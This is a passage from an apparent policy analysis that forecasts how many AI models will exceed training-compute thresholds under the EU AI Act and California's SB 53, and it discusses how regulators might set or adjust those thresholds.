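OpenAI's spending in 2024 suggests that Kumar and Manning's figure for the share of AI compute that trains released models, 40%, is much too high. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Their spending also suggests that 40% is too high.

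| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs of released models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the Chinese companies' final runs from each model's training compute, chip utilisation and the rental price of the chips. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share is at least 12.2%.

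The table shows shares of spending. Final runs' share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher, because developers keep their chips busy during a final run but lose time to failed jobs and debugging during experiments. But the figures leave out inference. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If final runs still made up a tenth of R&D, they used about 5% of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

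Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on training models at $4.1 billion, roughly 40% of its total expenses of about $9.7 billion. This share measures something different from the earlier figure, because the total includes staff and the $4.1 billion probably includes experiments and unreleased models.

Because the forecast starts from the compute of known models, a change in this share matters more than its exact level. If all developers halved the share of compute they use for released models and the LMS stayed the same, the short formula would give about four fewer new models a year above any threshold well below the frontier. That is a small part of the 47 new models the formula gives for 10^25 FLOP in 2028, but more than half of the seven for 10^26 FLOP in 2025.

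Total compute has grown roughly as the forecasts assumed. The peak computing power of all AI chips sold to date rose 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch AI's estimates. Dean had forecast 2.25-fold growth a year. The 4.6 in the report's title refers to the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and the connections between chips, so it is the wrong figure for forecasting training compute. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, close to the 4.1-fold annual growth in Kumar and Manning's forecast.

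### Undisclosed compute and missing models

Secrecy about training compute makes it hard to count the models above a threshold, and it can also distort the inputs of the next forecast. If only three models exceeded 10^26 FLOP in 2025, the largest model's share (LMS) of the year's compute was about 54%. If five other companies had each trained a model as large as Grok 4 without disclosing the compute, the year's total would rise from about 9 × 10^26 to 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP, and the LMS would fall to 15%, almost exactly Kumar and Manning's median. In that case, a forecaster who used only the disclosed models would set the LMS far too high and predict too few models for later years.

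Small models missing from the database have a larger effect on the count above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI warns that the true number of models two to three orders of magnitude below the frontier could be at least four times its projection. Kumar and Manning use the same database, so a similar correction should apply to their forecast. About 28 of the models they expect above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 will be more than two orders of magnitude below the largest model of their year, according to the short formula. Multiplying those 28 by four adds about 85 models and raises the median from 165 to 250.

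This correction is rough, but its result is close to the 230 models that the formula gives when k is 0.8. A median of 230 to 250 models worldwide therefore seems more realistic than 165. Kumar and Manning's highest estimate, 359, would require more missing models than the known gap suggests, though that gap may be incomplete.

The world has enough hardware to train many more medium-sized models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, so companies and institutions outside those five had the equivalent of at least 5.8 million. With 1% of that, they could train about 70 models of 10^25 FLOP a year. Most of them have other uses for their chips, but using slightly more of them for training could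 add dozens of models.

### How the rules could change the count

A threshold gives developers a reason to stay below it. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that their forecast could be too high because regulation may make companies less willing to release large models. Neither they nor Epoch AI estimates the size of this effect.

The short formula gives a rough upper limit on how much the count would fall if developers reduced training compute to avoid the threshold. A developer with a model slightly above the threshold could do this and accept somewhat worse performance, but one that had planned to use ten times the threshold would have to give up far more. At 14.6 new models per order of magnitude, about four models a year use between one and two times the threshold compute. If all of their developers reduced their compute, the total at the end of 2028 would fall by about 18.

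If there were more small models, more developers would also be near the threshold. With k at 0.8, the formula gives about 14 new models in 2028 between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers avoiding the threshold could then offset part of the increase from missing models.

Developers can also lower their officially counted compute without giving up as much performance, for example through distillation, since the European Commission does not count the parent model's training compute. In the American states, small companies have less reason to avoid the threshold because they have only the lighter duties.

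Withholding a model from the EU reduces the AI Office's caseload but leaves the worldwide count unchanged. A forecaster who expects some companies to do this should subtract the withheld models only from the EU forecast.

Developers may also restrict a model for reasons unrelated to the thresholds. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its capabilities and gave a limited set of partners access for defensive cybersecurity. A forecaster who counts only general releases would leave it out, although American state laws can apply to the developer of such a model.

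### Pauses, blocked releases and physical limits

Governments and companies delayed several models in 2026. In June, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 publicly yet, Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. The government was to approve access customer by customer, and OpenAI hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. The delay came from concerns about cyberattacks, which had also blocked Anthropic's Fable earlier that month.

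OpenAI also stopped some work itself. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused training of its latest models, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

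These events probably changed the number of models very little. A delay of a few weeks moves a model into the next year's count only if it happens near the end of December. By November, Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI built that model from the same pre-training run as GPT-6.1, shelving GPT-6.1 did not change the count of training runs.

A longer pause would lower the count more. Kumar and Manning forecast 40 new models in 2027. OpenAI had eight of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, and if it kept that share but released nothing for half of 2027, there would be about five fewer new models that year. If every developer stopped releasing models for six months, there would be about 20 fewer, and the total at the end of 2027 would be 97 instead of 117, still within the forecast's interval of 76 to 201. Developers would probably release some of the delayed models the following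 year.

Chips and power are unlikely to limit the number of models above 10^25 FLOP. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) reports that the largest data centre in December 2025 could complete more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to complete more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. At that rate, it could train 306 such models, the upper end of Kumar and Manning's interval for 2028, in about six weeks. A single run of 10^28 FLOP would occupy the site for about two months, so physical limits matter much more for the highest thresholds.

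A slowdown in the growth of compute would also reduce the count only gradually. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report some signs that growth in new AI computing capacity has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may be a lull between chip generations. Training runs may also stop getting longer, which Epoch AI thinks could slow the growth in training compute after 2027. It attributes about a third of that growth since 2018 to longer runs. Without that third, training compute would grow about 2.9 times a year instead of five. By the short formula, developers would then release about three fewer models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028.

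### How to read an interval

A forecaster has to adjust Kumar and Manning's intervals for everything they leave out. The table shows which way each omission pushes the count.

| Omission | Effect on the count | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Small models missing from the database | Raises both ends, especially the upper one | Thresholds far below the frontier |
| Large models with undisclosed compute | Raises both ends | 10^26 FLOP and above |
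| Post-training compute missing from the records | Raises both ends | Models slightly below a threshold |
| More compute for experiments and inference | Lowers both ends | Thresholds near the frontier |
| Developers staying below a threshold | Lowers both ends slightly | Models slightly above a threshold |
| Models withheld from the EU | Lowers both ends | EU caseload only |
| Pauses and blocked releases | Lowers the lower end | Counts for a single year |

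For 10^25 FLOP in 2028, the upward corrections are probably larger than the downward ones. Missing small models could add about 85 to the median, while a six-month pause by every developer would remove roughly 20. If the missing models raise the whole interval in proportion to the median, 103 to 306 becomes about 155 to 465. A count as low as 103 is therefore probably less likely than the published interval implies, and a count above 306 more likely. For 10^26 FLOP in the next year or two, the upward and downward corrections are closer in size, so it makes more sense to widen the interval at both ends.

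A regulator deciding how many people to hire should also weigh the harm of hiring too few against the harm of hiring too many. If being one official short does three times as much harm as having one too many, the regulator does the least harm on average by hiring for the 75th percentile of the forecast, the number of models that has a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. In general, the right percentile is the harm per missing official divided by the sum of the harms per missing and per unnecessary official, here 3/(3+1).

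In Kumar and Manning's main forecast for the end of 2028, the 75th percentile is about 213 models if the upper half of the distribution is roughly lognormal. Keeping the AI safety unit's 2026 ratio of staff to models would then take about 110 people, compared with 86 for the median. With the correction for missing models, it would take nearly 170. These figures use worldwide counts, so the office should first subtract the models it expects will not be offered in the EU.

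## Choosing or changing a threshold with a forecast in hand

Under Kumar and Manning's median assumptions, a regulator who can examine 15 new models a year needs a threshold of about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2027 and four times that in 2028. The European threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can raise it without new legislation, but a higher threshold would exempt models as capable as some that the current one covers.

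### What regulators can change

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission updates the threshold through a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers in an existing law. The measure takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, a period either body can extend by another three. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators of capability. It can also designate a model below the threshold under Article 51 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in the category.

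California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can change the 10^26 threshold, because doing so requires amending the statute.

### Where the European decision stands

Experts and governments began pressing the Commission to raise the threshold before the duties took effect. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) reports that independent experts who had helped draft the risk-related parts of the Code of Practice called for a higher threshold in July 2025. The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that chairs of the drafting process had publicly suggested 10^26 FLOP, which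 would leave the AI Office with far fewer models. The speaker compares that amount to Claude 3, but Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in that family, used at most 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would fall below the suggested threshold.

France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025 and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

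When the Commission proposed that simplification in November, CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the proposal failed to raise an "outdated compute threshold", Euronews reported. As of April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, according to Bertuzzi. The simplification law took effect on 27 July 2026 and left the duties for general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

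The Commission now has a scientific panel, appointed in June 2026, to give it formal advice on model classification, among other subjects, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Bengio is a member, and the panel's expertise includes compute measurement. It held a special meeting on 9 October, but the Commission lists the subjects as loss of control over models, how easily people can monitor them, and AI systems that improve themselves. The panel does not appear to have published any advice on the threshold.

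As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used its power to amend the threshold. A forecaster should therefore keep 10^25 as the default for 2027 and give a separate count for 10^26, the alternative with the most prominent support.

### How each option changes the count

Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models would exceed a frontier-connected threshold, which is set relative to the largest training run to date. In their example, the regulator identifies the largest existing model at the start of a three-month period. Additional duties apply to any model trained during that period with more than a tenth of the compute used for that largest model.

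The table compares fixed thresholds with frontier-connected ones, with 90% intervals in brackets. The figures for fixed thresholds are approximate because they are differences between the yearly medians.

| Threshold | New models in 2026 | In 2027 | In 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2 | 8 | 17 |
| About a third of the largest run | 7 (2–16) | 8 (3–15) | 8 (3–17) |
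| A tenth of the largest run | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |
| About a thirtieth of the largest run | 22 (11–46) | 24 (11–50) | 23 (11–55) |

Raising the threshold once only delays growth in the number of models it covers. A threshold of 10^26 would cover 34 new models in 2028, about as many as 10^25 covers in 2026. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 at the start of 2027, the total would fall from 77 to 24, then rise to 81 by the end of 2028.

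To keep the annual count steady, the threshold has to rise as fast as the largest model's training compute. If that compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the threshold has to rise tenfold about every 1.6 years. If it grew only 2.9-fold a year, as it might once training runs stop getting longer, a tenfold rise every 2.2 years would be enough.

A frontier-connected threshold makes this adjustment automatically, so the median forecast of how many models it captures hardly changes. But the actual number could vary a lot from year to year. From 2020 to 2023, the yearly numbers of new models within one order of magnitude of the largest were 7, 19, 16 and 11. All four fell within the simulation's intervals, but its median for 2021 was 9. A regulator who had hired enough staff for that median would have faced about twice as many models as planned.

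The stable median also depends on the largest model's share of the year's compute (LMS). Kumar and Manning set the largest model of 2024 to the size of GPT-4o, and their simulation gives 31 models within one order of magnitude of it, about twice as many as in later years. GPT-4o used only about 7% of that year's total compute, which left enough for many other models of similar size. If several companies again train models of about the same size, the number will rise again.

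The legislator also has to decide whether a model stays in the category after larger models are trained. If it does, a threshold at a tenth of the largest run's compute adds about 60 models over four years (14, 15, 16 and 15 in 2025 to 2028). If a model leaves when its compute falls below that threshold, the short formula gives a steady total of about 20, 15 from the current year and the rest from the year before. Under the second rule, a regulator who monitors models after release would have about a third as many to watch at the end of 2028.

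A frontier-connected threshold also requires someone to know the size of the largest run. A tenth of Grok 4's run, the largest publicly known, is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the frontier kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, a tenth of the true largest run was about 3 × 10^26 FLOP by September 2026. By the short formula, the lower of these two thresholds covers about 11 more new models a year than the higher one. The Commission may know the true figure from confidential notifications, but it would still have to publish the resulting threshold, because a company planning a training run could not work it out from public information.

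### Finding the threshold for a given capacity

Forecasters usually start with a threshold and estimate how many models will exceed it. A regulator with a limited staff has the opposite problem. Suppose an office can examine N new models a year. Rearranging the short formula for Kumar and Manning's method gives the threshold T that produces this number, where M is the training compute of the year's largest model:

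T = M / 10^(N × LMS / 2.3)

For 15 models and an LMS of 0.158, the exponent is 15 × 0.158 / 2.3, or 1.03, and 10^1.03 is 10.7. The threshold should therefore be the largest model's compute divided by 10.7. In 2027 the largest model is projected to use 4.0 × 10^27 FLOP, so the threshold is 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

If the LMS is 0.05, the exponent is only 0.33 and the threshold is a little less than half of the largest model's compute. But the largest model is also smaller, at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 5% of the 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP of total training compute implied for 2027. The threshold is therefore 6.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

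| FLOP | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | 8.3 × 10^27 | 2.6 × 10^28 | 1.0 × 10^29 |
| Largest model, LMS 0.158 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 4.0 × 10^27 | 1.7 × 10^28 |
| Threshold for 15 new models | 1.2 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| Largest model, LMS 0.05 | 4.2 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 5.2 × 10^27 |
| Threshold for 15 new models | 2.0 × 10^26 | 6.0 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 |

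The two assumptions about the LMS lead to thresholds that differ by a factor of only 1.6. With an LMS of 0.05, the largest model uses a third as much training compute as under the other assumption, but there are three times as many models per order of magnitude, so the threshold has to be much closer to the largest model's compute.

A regulator can find a safe threshold without knowing what the LMS will be. For any total compute, the threshold that yields N models is highest when the LMS is 1/N. That highest threshold is the total compute divided by eN (about 2.7N). For 15 models, this is about one forty-first of the total, or 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 2027. With that threshold, the formula gives 12 new models if the LMS is 0.158, 14 if it is 0.05, and never more than 15. The actual number could still be higher by chance or if total compute exceeds the forecast.

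An absolute threshold that is reset each year from total compute is less sensitive to the LMS than a frontier-connected one. Suppose a regulator expects an LMS of 0.158 in 2027 and it turns out to be 0.05. An absolute threshold of 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP then covers 24 new models instead of 15, while a frontier-connected threshold set at a tenth of the largest run covers 46. The frontier-connected threshold does better if the regulator is wrong about total compute. If total compute is twice as large as expected and the LMS is 0.158 as forecast, the absolute threshold covers 19 models, while the frontier-connected one still covers about 15.

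The resulting threshold is very sensitive to the office's capacity. With an LMS of 0.158, an office that can examine one more model a year can lower its threshold by about 15%. If a third of the world's new models never reach the EU market, 15 models in the EU correspond to about 22 worldwide, and the threshold for 2027 falls from 3.8 × 10^26 to about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The Commission should therefore estimate the share of models offered in the EU before choosing a threshold.

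The office may also want to keep one threshold for several years. At 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the formula gives about 11 new models in 2027 and 19 in 2028, an average of 15 a year. The office would have spare capacity in the first year and a backlog in the second.

Fifteen new models a year would be manageable for the AI Office's evaluation unit. According to Stan, the unit had 36 people in July, which is about 2.4 per new model. But nobody outside the Commission knows how many staff a thorough evaluation requires. Erben and colleagues say the Commission needs to clarify the AI Office's expected capacity, among other things, before anyone can choose a threshold.

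### The dispute over raising the threshold

Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. They argue that compute thresholds work best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10^25 covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Examining these older models takes staff away from new ones, where an evaluation is more likely to find something unexpected. The rules can also discourage research institutions and smaller developers from entering the European market.

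Their concern about numbers rests partly on a very uncertain forecast. They warn of hundreds of models above 10^25 FLOP by 2026 under aggressive projections, and the intervals in their own projection, for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, range from 25 to 2,007 models. The true number in late 2026 would have to be several times the extrapolated 67 to match the aggressive projections. The case for a higher threshold is stronger for 2028, when even the median forecast is 165 models.

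The wording of the AI Act also supports a threshold that moves. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP was close to the frontier in 2023 but not by 2026. With a fixed threshold, the Act therefore presumes high-impact capabilities in more and more models that do not meet its definition.

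The main objection to a threshold that rises with the frontier is that a model does not become safe because someone else has built a better one. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon can still do so after more capable models are released. If the threshold rose from 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 to 3.8 × 10^26 in 2027, a model trained with compute between those two levels would need a full risk assessment in 2026, but an exact copy would be exempt a year later.

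Better algorithms make this worse. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would then take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2029. By 2029 a developer could build such a model without exceeding even the current European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. To keep covering the same level of capability, the Commission would have to divide the threshold by three every year. By the short formula, lowering it to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP over two years adds about 14 new models in 2028. The real increase would be much larger, because the database behind the formula omits most models that small.

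Erben and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency gains are a reason to lower thresholds. But they regard lowering as a last resort, because it would bring many older systems into the category, and they would rather rely on other rules for capabilities that have become widespread. They also expect society to adapt. For example, other AI models may help defend against a risk, so a once-dangerous capability may stop being dangerous.

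How far society can adapt probably depends on the risk. Software companies can fix the vulnerabilities that one generation of models finds, so a later model with the same skill does less damage. Defences against a new pathogen take much longer to build. Raising the threshold is therefore easier to justify for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, but a compute threshold cannot distinguish between the two.

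Providers below the threshold do not notify the Commission, so a higher threshold would be less risky if officials had another way to find dangerous models, such as regularly testing widely available ones.

If the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-5, would probably have been exempt, and only two of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list would have remained in the category. By late 2026 most leading models were probably above 10^26 FLOP, so the same change would do less harm now.

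The Commission can also reduce the work per model without exempting any. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a provider that has shown its largest model to be safe has little left to do under the Code for smaller models with similar safeguards. The speaker cites Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, where most of the effort would go into Opus, the largest. If a typical provider releases three models together, the total work is close to one full assessment instead of three. Recommendations published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, would have the Commission go further by stating that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. Providers of older models would then have less to assess but would still have to notify the Commission.

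Lighter duties still seem a better first step than a higher threshold, but they do little to reduce the number of notifications and contested presumptions. If those alone exceed the office's capacity, the Commission will have to raise the threshold as well.

### Adjusting the threshold regularly

Erben and colleagues propose a procedure for changing the threshold repeatedly. The regulator first decides how many of the most compute-intensive models it wants to cover, based on its own capacity and the number of leading developers. It then sets the threshold high enough to last until the next review. Training compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, so a regulator that reviews the threshold every six months has to allow for compute to roughly double between reviews.

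At each review, the regulator would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much the capabilities of recent models have improved, any evidence on algorithmic efficiency, and the results of its risk assessments. If the assessments consistently show that the covered models pose little risk, that is a reason to raise the threshold. Because training runs take two to six months, the regulator should publish a non-binding range for future thresholds so that a company does not face new duties halfway through a run.

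Erben and colleagues considered linking the threshold directly to the largest training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. They see three problems. Developers could not plan ahead with confidence, the threshold would not account for algorithmic efficiency, and leading companies might time their disclosures to influence it. For instance, a company that announced a very large run could lift the threshold above its rivals' models or its own smaller ones. Using the growth trend of several frontier models instead of a single run would make such manipulation harder.

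Their summary recommends reviews twice a year, but their detailed discussion leans towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. The two are compatible if the body monitors developments all year and can call an extra review. Continuous assessment lets officials build up technical knowledge, but it also means companies might face a change at any time. Every version of the procedure gives companies some chance to influence the result by choosing what to disclose and when.

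Twice-yearly changes would fit poorly with the procedure for delegated acts. If Parliament or the Council extended its objection period to six months, a new threshold would take effect just as the next review was due. If the compute used in the largest run grows 4.1-fold a year, it doubles in those six months, which adds four or five new models a year above any fixed threshold. The Commission could allow for the delay by setting the threshold for the year after the decision. It might also adopt a schedule of increases in a single act, although nobody has tested whether its powers allow this.

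### Alternatives to a compute threshold

Sara Hooker questions whether compute tracks risk, which is a more basic objection than disputing the number chosen. In her 2024 critique, she concludes that compute thresholds, as governments had implemented them, are shortsighted and likely to fail. More mildly, the civil-society group Partnership on AI describes the threshold in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* as an imprecise proxy for risk and hopes for updates as methods improve.

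Erben and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They say the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, and that compute-based rules would stop working if developers kept reusing old base models and improved them after pre-training with little extra compute. They saw no sign of that in 2025. Like Heim and Koessler, they still consider compute the best early measure, and they point out that individual designation can make up for some of its errors. Designation can do so only if officials look for dangerous models below the threshold.

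A capability threshold would address the objection directly. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. An analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons points out that DeepSeek has shown developers can reach frontier capabilities with less compute, and suggests adding benchmarks and capability indicators to the threshold. A capability test would bring efficient models like DeepSeek's into the category and remove large ones that perform poorly.

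Nobody has published a forecast of how many models would pass a capability test, and the number would depend on how the regulator defined passing. If the standard were a fixed score, the count would probably grow faster than under a fixed compute threshold, because better algorithms would let more developers reach the score each year. The count could stay fairly stable if models passed by scoring close to the best model. Under either standard, developers could train a model to do badly on the test. Capability tests work better as a second stage after a compute threshold, to exempt harmless models above it and find dangerous ones below it.

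Regulators could also count users. Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, thresholds could take account of how a provider will place a model on the market or how many users it may affect. Under Annex XIII, which contains the criteria for designating individual models, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The European Commission (2025) has published external studies on reach and high-impact capabilities in the same series as Erben and colleagues' report.

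If a threshold is based on a model's number of users, the number of models above it depends on how concentrated the market is, and hardly at all on the growth of training compute. If most customers use a few popular services, few models could exceed the user threshold even while hundreds exceed 10^25 FLOP. A user threshold suits risks that grow with use, such as errors that affect many people at once. It works badly for a model that could help a single user cause a catastrophe, or for one that a company uses only internally or has not yet released.

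Regulating companies instead of models would avoid some of the counting problems, since a company is easier to identify than a model that its developer keeps updating. The number of companies is also smaller (12 for the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list) and probably grows more slowly, because new models from an existing developer don't add to it.

A company-based rule still needs a criterion for which companies to cover. The American states use revenue for their heavier duties, which leaves out a well-funded start-up that trains a very large model before it has anything to sell. A criterion based on research or computing spending would include the start-up, but a regulator would need access to accounts that most private companies do not publish. Someone would also have to decide which of a covered company's models to test, since a general safety policy shows little about what a particular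 model can do.

The EU could not switch to such a rule through a delegated act, because the AI Act attaches its systemic-risk duties to models. The Commission can get some of the benefit by organising its supervision around companies, as the AI Office seems to have begun doing with its requests for information. It would then need to forecast how many companies will have a model above 10^25 FLOP and how many new models will be close enough to the frontier to need their own evaluation.
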